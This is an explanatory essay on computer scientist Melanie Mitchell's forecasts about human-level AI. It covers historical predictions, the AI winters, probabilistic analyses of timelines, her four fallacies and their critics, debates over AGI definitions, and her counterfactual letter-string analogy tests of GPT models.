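# Melanie Mitchell's views on AI timelines and forecasts of general intelligence

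## Early forecasts of human-level AI, the AI winters, and Mitchell's start in the field

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1980s, and since 2018 she has said publicly that machines with human-level general intelligence are a long way off. Journalists and other researchers cite her forecasts because she is a sceptic from inside the field and because she argues from its history. AI researchers have confidently promised human-level machines by specific dates before, and those dates passed without them.

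*Human-level AI*, the field's original goal, means a machine with the general intelligence of a person, one that can do many kinds of task and use what it learned from one in another. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a name from the early 2000s for the same thing, though its definition is unsettled and companies often narrow it to "cognitive tasks" or "economically valuable work". *Narrow AI* does one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. A *timeline* is a forecast of when human-level AI or AGI will arrive. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes a field that cycles between *AI springs*, when predictions are optimistic and investment is heavy, and *AI winters*, when disappointment sets in and funding falls.

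### The forecasts of 1960 to 1970

Four early forecasts recur in Mitchell's papers and talks.

| Forecast | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon, 1961 | A robot close to those of science fiction, in 10 or 15 years | 1971–1976 | Missed. Stanford's robot Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor |
| Herbert Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines able to do any human work, within 20 years | 1980 or 1985 | Missed. Commercial AI programs each handled one narrow domain |
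| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s | Missed. The field was in its second winter |
| Minsky, as *Life* magazine quoted him, 1970 | Average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | 1973–1978 | Missed. Minsky denied having said it |

These lines may not represent what their authors believed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He agreed that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, but thought that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known quotations.

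Simon's forecast is the hardest to explain away. A founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, he made it in 1960, though Mitchell uses the year of the reprint in the slides of a 2022 talk, also called *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work on rough terrain, in some kinds of problem solving and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. That inference is shaky, because comparative advantage is about relative productivity, and a person can have it in a job that a machine does better, so long as the machine's lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's claim about technology was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", and the qualifications that followed were about economics.

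The remark about robots by Shannon, the founder of information theory, is weaker evidence of a forecast of human-level AI. A robot "not too far from" science fiction could fall well short of a human mind. At a panel the same year, Shannon said that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any then in existence. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not think human-level AI was plausible within the next few decades.

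Minsky's 1967 forecast is better sourced than the one attributed to him in 1970. The 1967 forecast comes from his own book, and the words Mitchell replaced with an ellipsis make it stronger: Minsky was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The 1970 forecast is second-hand. Darrach (1970), a journalist writing in *Life*, reported that Minsky had promised him "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got the robot's name wrong and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Mitchell repeated the quotation in 2024, attributing it to Minsky without mentioning his denial.

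Better-documented early forecasts were available. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass human intelligence by about 1978. In 1970 he moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any human to 1994, give or take ten years.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, doubted these forecasts. At the 1961 panel, Minsky and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", tried to persuade him. Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could do with the right program. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" A few years later, he chaired the committee that caused the field's first serious setback.

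### Two winters

The US government had set up Pierce's committee in 1964 to assess machine translation. The members reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and none would soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 how little simple perceptrons could do. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the perceptron to fire on either input alone, and the threshold must be zero or higher for it to stay off when both inputs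 are off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. The proof doesn't apply to networks with more layers, but funding for neural-network research fell to almost nothing.

Programs built on logic, the main alternative, solved simplified problems but could not handle the complexity of real ones. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council, wrote that no part of it had yet made the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. At about the same time, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI funding under a new law that steered the agency from basic research towards military missions.

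*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) dates this first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Historians disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The change in forecasting is clearer, since Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973.

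Expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists, revived the field. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The US Department of Defense responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

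During this boom, at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel by describing a worst case. In five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. The Japanese government would get out of computing, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people called this condition the "AI Winter". McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the panel's transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

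Mitchell opens her 2021 paper with this passage and presents it as a warning of over-optimism, especially about self-driving cars. She replaces McDermott's mention of the Strategic Computing Initiative with "[funding]" and ends the excerpt before his next remark, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen". He wanted researchers to discipline themselves to prevent it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and more specific about what would go wrong. He said large companies were filling their new AI groups with people who had little training in the field. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank also recalled that ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do all those things in ten years. "It's been ten years," he said.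 "I haven't done them." Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, thought government funding was likely to continue.

It continued for about four years. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI programs, to 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative's cancellation of new spending on AI to 1988. Cheaper general-purpose workstations had overtaken the Lisp machines. Senator explains that expert systems gave unreliable answers near the limits of what their rules covered, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. Even a good one often saved little, since diagnosis, for instance, is a small part of a doctor's job. Senator dates the second winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, so the five-year date in McDermott's unlikely scenario was about right.

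This second bust, however, is poor evidence about timelines. Muehlhauser judged that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful narrow programs. The forecasts he examined included only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Mitchell later reasoned from AI's springs and winters to the arrival of human-level AI, but that history includes only one clear case of failed timelines, which ended around 1973.

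### Counting the forecasts

Famous forecasts may not have been typical. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two pieces of folklore. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", forecasters place the arrival of AI near the end of their own lives, just in time for it to save them. The data did not support this. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts by people whose lifespan they could estimate fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The data gave more support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert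 (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else in forecasting human-level AI, which they had theoretical reasons to expect. People become good at predictions when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that feedback. If the goal also depends on insights that no one has had yet, forecasters have no schedule to estimate from.

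The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date and not whether the forecaster was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong supplied new figures by group:

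| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the differences between groups are large. People trying to build AGI favoured dates in the next couple of decades. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away, so very long timelines were not unusual among them.

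The sample also relies heavily on two sources. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the same collection. Of these, 18 came from a tight-knit group of 1990s futurists, 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists probably gives a fairer picture of the field's views. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (after 2022). Armstrong's procedure took the median of any group, so a survey like this counts as one forecast.

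Forecasts of smaller steps offer a better test because their dates arrive sooner. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* compares researchers' predictions for particular milestones with what happened. The scorer found slight evidence that the researchers had known which areas would advance fastest. Text generation and coding advanced faster than they had predicted, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

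### *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and Copycat

Mitchell entered the field during the expert-systems boom, though expert systems had little to do with how she got there. She was a high school math teacher in New York, with a degree in mathematics and no computer science classes, when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's book about how intelligence can emerge from neurons that individually have none. In Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, she recalls that Hofstadter did not answer her letter or phone messages, so she called his office at ten at night, and he picked up. He hired her as a summer intern, and she followed him to the University of Michigan, where her graduate fellowship began in 1984.

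Hofstadter thought that the analogies people make without noticing were central to intelligence. For example, when a friend describes an argument with his wife about loading the dishwasher, you might say that the same thing happened to you, even though the details were different. You have found the gist of his story and mapped it onto your own life. Mitchell's doctoral project was Copycat, a program that did this with short strings of letters, a domain small enough for a computer of the time.

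In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what ijk changes to. The rule could be "replace the last letter with d", which gives ijd, or "replace every c with d", which leaves ijk unchanged. Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". All three rules fit the example, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to use. The answer ijl is better because it treats c and k as playing the same role in their strings.

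The puzzle gets harder with iijjkk. Applying the favoured rule literally gives iijjkl, which looks wrong to most people. They prefer iijjll, which requires reinterpreting "last letter" as "last pair of letters". Mitchell calls this conceptual slippage in her dissertation. Copycat built descriptions of the strings as it went, without a list of answers to look up. It explored many readings in parallel and put more effort into those that looked promising. Mitchell still describes general intelligence in similar terms, as the ability to learn a concept and adapt it to a new situation.

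Mitchell received her PhD in 1990, during the second AI winter, when researchers were renaming their projects as McDermott had imagined. She recalls being advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on her job applications.

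## 2018 to 2021: "more than a hundred years" and the argument from past springs and winters

Mitchell was most certain about her shortest-term forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay published in The New York Times on 5 November 2018, she wrote that she had seen similar predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well."

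She gave two examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had spoken of his company's AI getting "better than human level" at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had predicted that human-level AI would arrive by the mid-2020s. Neither was quite a "latest forecast", since Zuckerberg was describing a company goal in 2015 and Legg made his prediction in 2008, before the deep-learning boom that the essay is about.

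Her evidence was the odd mistakes that deep-learning systems made. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, a journal reprint of the essay, Mitchell (2019) recounts that Google Translate translated "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as a writing pen. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a living-room picture, vision programs misclassified other objects in the room. Mitchell concluded that these programs did not understand what they processed. She thought bigger networks and more data were unlikely to fix this without a return to the study of human intelligence. The mistakes show that the systems of 2018 lacked something, but they are weaker evidence about bigger networks, since more data might well correct an error like the mistranslation of "pen".

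### A century, and the concessions that came with it

Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, opens with a 2014 meeting at Google, where several researchers predicted general human-level AI within about 30 years. Mitchell writes that she had believed AI "would not get there in a century, let alone 30 years". Hearing such optimism from people she respected made her wonder whether she had underestimated the technology.

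Mitchell's view had changed little by the last chapter. Kassan's *Ten Years Away*, a review for *Skeptic* magazine, quotes her conclusion that AI was "far from general intelligence" and that superintelligence was not "anywhere on the horizon". He also quotes a more testable claim. Mitchell thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines could ever match people at translation and reading comprehension "exclusively from online data, with essentially no real understanding". The claim specifies both the tasks and the method, but its last phrase makes it harder to refute, because if a machine succeeded, one could say that it must have understood after all.

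The hundred-year figure comes from a December 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman asked how many years it would take to create human-level or superhuman intelligence, but called his own question unfair and said any answer would most likely be wrong. Mitchell replied, "Okay, I'll say more than a hundred years." She then cited a line by the mathematician Jack Schwartz, quoted in her book, that human-level intelligence is "a hundred Nobel prizes away". Schwartz's estimate is a number of discoveries, so converting it to a date requires an assumption about how fast they will come.

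Fridman asked whether general intelligence would come from something like human cognition or from scaling up existing methods. Mitchell guessed the former. She expected current approaches to keep improving at narrow tasks and then meet fundamental limits. "I might be wrong, but that's what I think," she said.

She had already made a larger concession, saying that brute force (huge networks and large amounts of data) had gone much further than she expected. If she had to bet, she said, people would need to understand their own minds to a significant extent before they could build intelligence, but she called this "a really big open question". In her view, brute-force methods have nothing to do with how minds work, so their success counts directly against the bet. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* (2021), she was still arguing that people might need this understanding first.

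Mitchell was referring mainly to the weaknesses of supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled. She agreed with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that learning without labels would probably be the key, and she expected it to be harder than people thought. Large language models, which learn by predicting unlabelled text, soon tested that expectation.

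It is also unclear what would prove Mitchell's forecast wrong. She believed that people would eventually build intelligent machines but did not know "how we will know for sure". Many people once thought only a generally intelligent machine could play chess well. When computers beat humans at chess, these people changed their idea of intelligence rather than conclude that the computers were generally intelligent.

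### The argument of the 2021 paper

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* gives no date at all. Set out as premises and a conclusion, Mitchell's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has repeatedly gone from confident predictions and heavy investment to disappointment.
2. One cause is that researchers understand intelligence poorly and reason about it from fallacies, which make human-level AI look closer than it is.
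3. Experts still fall for these fallacies, and deep learning is brittle, as earlier systems were: it makes unpredictable errors in situations that differ from its training data.
4. So confidence in near-term human-level AI is misplaced, and the cycle of springs and winters "is likely to continue".

This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that general intelligence is a century away. Mitchell also called it a matter of debate whether more layers and more training data could produce real understanding.

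Her recent examples of failed predictions are about self-driving cars. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year. Most of the forecasts of human-level AI she lists were for dates that had not yet arrived. In surveys from 2016 and 2018, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, expected superintelligent AI within his children's lifetime.

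Russell is an odd example of an optimist. Mitchell's slides for a January 2022 talk include his remark that his timeline of "say, eighty years" was considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. His estimate is only about twenty years shorter than Mitchell's own, and he was forecasting something harder to build.

### What a record of failure supports

Every forecast of human-level AI whose predicted date had passed by 2021 was too early. A forecast can't prove too late until human-level AI exists, so the errors would all be in that direction even if the forecasters had no bias towards optimism.

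Some forecasts were too pessimistic about goals that AI later reached. Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which did not have general intelligence, beat the world champion in 1997. In her book, Mitchell recounts Hofstadter admitting at the 2014 Google meeting that he had been "dead wrong".

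The absence of human-level AI is still some evidence about when it will come. A simple calculation, not Mitchell's, illustrates roughly how much. It assumes that every year since 1956, when the field began at a Dartmouth College workshop, has had the same unknown chance of producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years of failure, the probability of failure in the next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

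By the end of 2019 there had been 63 failures, so the probability of another was 64/65. For a hundred more in a row, the probability is

64/65 × 65/66 × … × 163/164 = 64/164, or about 39%.

Under this rule, "more than a hundred years" was possible but less likely than not, since the even-odds date was 64 years away, in 2083. The rule gives more support to Mitchell's 2018 claim. After 62 failures, it puts the probability of no human-level AI from 2019 to 2025 at 63/70, or 90%. That is a good reason to doubt Legg's date, but not enough to be "certain".

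The 39% depends heavily on the starting assumption. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects should have rejected those odds as too high in 1956.

Davidson instead chose a lower first-year chance by looking at comparable efforts. In one comparison, he listed 11 ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

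If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's rule stays the same, then after 63 years without success, the probability of another hundred is (N + 62)/(N + 162). The table compares this with the probability, calculated in 1956 from the same starting assumption, of no success in the first hundred years.

| First-year chance | No success in 100 years, as judged in 1956 | No success in the next 100 years, as judged after 63 failures |
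|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1% | 39% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 62% |
| 1/300 | 75% | 78% |
| 1/1000 | 91% | 91% |

With any of Davidson's values, a forecast of more than a century was more likely right than wrong. But the record of failure raised that probability only slightly, by three percentage points at 1/300 and by less than one at 1/1000. Davidson similarly found that the failure so far was "not strong evidence" for a low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who put that chance below about 5% needed some other reason to think the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years.

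His overall estimate was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, where AGI meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. That left an 80% chance that AGI would arrive later or never, so Mitchell's guess was not extreme by the standards of this method.

However, Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close existing systems were to AGI, which is a large omission. His results also depend on the unit he counted. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' working time and 15% when he counted computing power, because the last two were growing fast. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the report, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI and so no sensible probability to give it. If that is right, the percentages mean little, and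 the record of failure doesn't favour any particular timeline.

### The four fallacies and their critics

A long timeline therefore needs direct evidence that human-level AI is hard to build. Mitchell's is in the four fallacies.

Mitchell calls the first fallacy "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". People see a machine do something impressive and assume that the whole field has moved closer to general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which had been described as a "step toward general intelligence".

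Critics thought GPT-3 was a bad example. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* argued that it was already somewhat general, perhaps 1% of the way to general intelligence, compared with 0.001% for a chess program. The reviewer more or less admits that these figures are made up. A reader in a forum discussion of Mitchell's paper made a better argument, that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a handful of examples, which is called few-shot learning. Mitchell treats the ability to use what one has learned in new situations as a mark of real learning, so it is hard to say that a system that does some of this is no progress toward general intelligence. She could still answer that nobody knew how many more steps there were.

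The second fallacy is "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard". People see, talk and walk without conscious effort, so they underestimate how complicated these things are. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell's example is DeepMind researchers' claim that Go is among "the most challenging of domains". Go is challenging for people, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades would be much harder for a machine.

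Nobody in these exchanges disputed Moravec's observation, though the reviewer thought researchers had already absorbed it. In the forum discussion, one reader argued that if chess and Go were easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another replied that board games are finite, while mathematics is open-ended. Mitchell could not give the same reply, because her paper lists "solving complex mathematical problems" among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. Moravec's observation is therefore relevant to how a forecaster defines AGI. A machine that excelled at what people find hard but failed at charades might come close to AGI defined as the ability to do economically valuable work, and still be far from human-level intelligence in Mitchell's sense.

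The third fallacy, "the lure of wishful mnemonics", takes its name from a 1976 article by Drew McDermott, who later described the "AI Winter". McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. Mitchell extended the point to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on a dataset with "Reading Comprehension" in its name, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a program can score well without comprehension by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the test data that point to the right answer.

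Both the reviewer and the forum reader accepted most of this. The reviewer thought the remedy was better journalism, since researchers can easily translate "AlphaGo's goal" into the mathematical function that the program minimises. Mitchell had anticipated this reply and argued that the shorthand also unconsciously shapes how experts think about their systems. Even if she is right, the fallacy only weakens one kind of evidence for short timelines, and a misleading test score can't be used to measure how much progress is still needed.

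The fourth fallacy, "Intelligence is all in the brain", drew the most criticism. If thinking is just computation in the brain, one can estimate when human-level AI will arrive by estimating when computers will match the brain's capacity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, reasoned this way about understanding documents at a human level. He said that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks had billions, so they were "a few orders of magnitude off", and that hardware engineers would close the gap.

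Mitchell countered with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. Some of it suggests that people build abstract concepts from physical experience, and that the brain's systems for thinking are closely tied to those for sensing and moving. She also doubted that intelligence could be separated from emotions and common sense. If she is right, the date when computers match the brain's computing power does not predict when general intelligence will arrive, and machines will not reach a purely rational superintelligence before they have common sense.

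The reviewer replied that the body could at most multiply the required computing power by 2, 10 or 100. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so it would delay human-level AI by about 13 years if computing power doubled every two years. The reply misses Mitchell's point, which is about where concepts come from, not how much calculation they take.

The forum reader asked what embodiment requires. If it means combining several senses, OpenAI's CLIP already linked images with text. If it means perceiving and acting, programs that learn to play games by trial and error already did both. One of the review's commenters answered more definitely that a body lets a learner experiment. For example, pushing a block and comparing the result with what happens when the block is left alone teaches cause and effect more cleanly than thousands of hours of video. But the commenter thought a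 robot or a good simulation would be enough, and it isn't obvious that either would take a century to build.

Another objection is that the evidence concerns people, and a machine might be intelligent in some other way. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop for a project that Mitchell led, calls it "too hasty" to assume that such traits are quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. This is a possible answer, but it shows only that the traits may be necessary. A forecast of more than a hundred years requires them to be both necessary and very hard to reproduce. The reviewer had some evidence against the second condition, because systems trained on human data pick up human biases without anyone intending it.

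Another participant in the forum discussion wished that Mitchell and Marcus would build models and make quantified predictions. Without such predictions, the participant could not tell whether Mitchell's and Marcus's timelines were longer or shorter than those of people who had published numbers. A reply noted that Mitchell did mention timelines of a century or more "here and there". Another comment pointed to a tweet that seemed like "vague backtracking" on those timelines.

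## After ChatGPT: Mitchell's case against AGI forecasts and her tests of language models

In a podcast interview, Mitchell asked how anyone could expect human-level intelligence "in just like 20–30 years". The interview probably took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because she mentioned an article she had seen that day about DeepMind's new results on matrix multiplication, which came out in October 2022. She was explaining why Ray Kurzweil's predictions of runaway machine intelligence had not worried her in the 1990s, so she may have been describing what she thought then rather than making a new forecast.

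Her main reason was that Kurzweil extrapolated from hardware. Computers were improving exponentially, but knowledge of how intelligence works was not. She also recalled a DARPA project that had tried to recreate a cat's intelligence with neural networks and failed completely. She probably meant SyNAPSE, which began in 2008 and spent about $5 million on brain-like chips from IBM. A small project on unusual hardware is weak evidence about large networks trained on text. Mitchell said in the interview that people lack intuitions about statistical models of that size.

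GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Microsoft researchers saw "sparks of AGI" in it, and current and former Google executives announced that AGI was already here. Mitchell (2024) quoted these claims in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, published in *Science*, along with a forecast of "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". She didn't name the forecaster, but her link leads to an interview with Shane Legg, whose mid-2020s forecast she had dismissed in 2018. This time she offered no forecast of her own and argued that nobody had settled what AGI meant.

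### The case against AGI forecasts in 2024

According to Mitchell, the definition of AGI stopped including physical tasks once researchers learned that folding laundry is harder for a machine than winning at chess. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's definition covers "most economically valuable work", where "most" excludes jobs that need physical skill. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell adds that AGI came to mean whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

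This affects timelines because an easier goal should take less time to reach. A forecast of AGI by 2028 and a forecast of human-level AI in more than a hundred years could both be right if the first covers only work at a computer and the second includes physical tasks such as laundry. But much paid work happens at computers, so reaching the narrower goal would still be a very big change.

Mitchell also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. One influential definition in AI is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which suggests that engineers could keep increasing it. Most cognitive scientists, she wrote, would instead describe a complex mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. Many also doubt that the "cognitive" part can be separated from the body, the emotions and a social life. If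 they are right, fast progress in some abilities doesn't show when the others will follow. The others could still come quickly, because developers could add them one at a time even if intelligence isn't a single quantity.

Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University who works on AGI, translated the article into Chinese and published a short reply with it. He argued that a definition of intelligence must leave out biological details, because it should cover people, animals, groups and perhaps aliens. He also argued that a machine might need bodily experience to learn a particular skill and still have a general-purpose way of learning. Xu agreed with Mitchell that the field needed a theory of intelligence and had no clear definition of AGI.

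The *Science* article also addresses the idea that an AGI would rewrite its own software and quickly become superintelligent. Mitchell thought this unlikely if intelligence depends on many interacting abilities and on a surrounding culture. She argued that such a system would probably not have "seamless access" to its underlying software, just as people can't easily re-engineer their brains. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI system's code and weights are files that can be copied and edited, unlike people's neurons. A system that could do an AI researcher's job could help build its successor without understanding itself any better than people understand themselves. Mitchell also noted that people have raised their collective intelligence without re-engineering their brains, by creating computers, schools and libraries. Her argument is stronger against the claim that improvement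 would be very fast, since schools and libraries took a long time to build.

Her last argument was that intuitions about AI have a bad record. Many pioneers expected programs based on logic to capture all of human intelligence. Others thought translation and conversation, like chess, would require general intelligence. They were wrong, and Mitchell concluded that human-level intelligence is more complex than researchers had expected.

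The record of AI forecasts includes errors in both directions. Anyone who thought that translation required general intelligence would have expected good machine translation later than it came. Mitchell was close to this position in her 2019 book, where she doubted that machines could match people at translation without real understanding. Five years later, she listed translation among the tasks that had not required general intelligence. She did not quite contradict herself, because translating is an easier standard than translating as well as people do. But if AGI means the ability to do cognitive tasks, overestimating what such tasks require is at least as relevant to its timeline as the optimism of the 1960s.

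Mitchell wanted evidence instead of intuitions, and she didn't think exams written for people could provide it. She told Scientific American that a machine that does well on such an exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do. Its training data may have included similar questions. Her own experiments use puzzles that are easy for people, in versions that are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

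### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Mitchell had studied letter-string puzzles since Copycat, her doctoral project. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, without any training on the task, did better on most types of these puzzles than 57 undergraduates did on average. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

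In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether GPT-3 could have relied on similar puzzles in its training data. They set the same types of puzzle in made-up alphabets, some with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved to new positions and others with symbols in place of letters. A similar study used an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. In this alphabet, if bfzt changes to bfzn, then pdic should change to pdis, because n follows t and s follows c.

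Lewis and Mitchell recruited 136 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the made-up alphabets as with the normal one. The models did worse with the rearranged alphabets, and even worse with symbols.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then extended the method to two more of Webb's tests. In one, the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of numbers. In the other, the solver reads a story and decides which of two others has the same pattern of cause and effect.

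| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number grid, missing entry at bottom right | 72% | 81% |
| Number grid, missing entry anywhere | 77% | 48% |
| Grid with symbols in place of numbers | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original grids and on the stories overall, but its accuracy depended on details that should have made no difference. Moving the gap lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points. The effect of story order is less certain because there were only 18 stories. Replacing numbers with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, so not every unfamiliar version made it much less accurate.

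People were not always robust either. When a letter puzzle required one further generalisation, such as applying the rule to doubled letters, they got only 36% right, against 33% for GPT-3 and 27% for GPT-4. People's accuracy on these puzzles also fell substantially when symbols replaced the letters. The clear gap in robustness between people and models holds mainly for the simplest letter strings.

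Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered another explanation for the letter-string results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the made-up alphabets tested counting, which language models were known to be bad at. On their version of the puzzles, GPT-4 alone got about 22% right, but when it could write and run code, it did about as well as people. Without being told to, it used the code to look up each letter's position in the alphabet. When the researchers instructed it not to run code, its score fell to about 22%. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step without code raised its score somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

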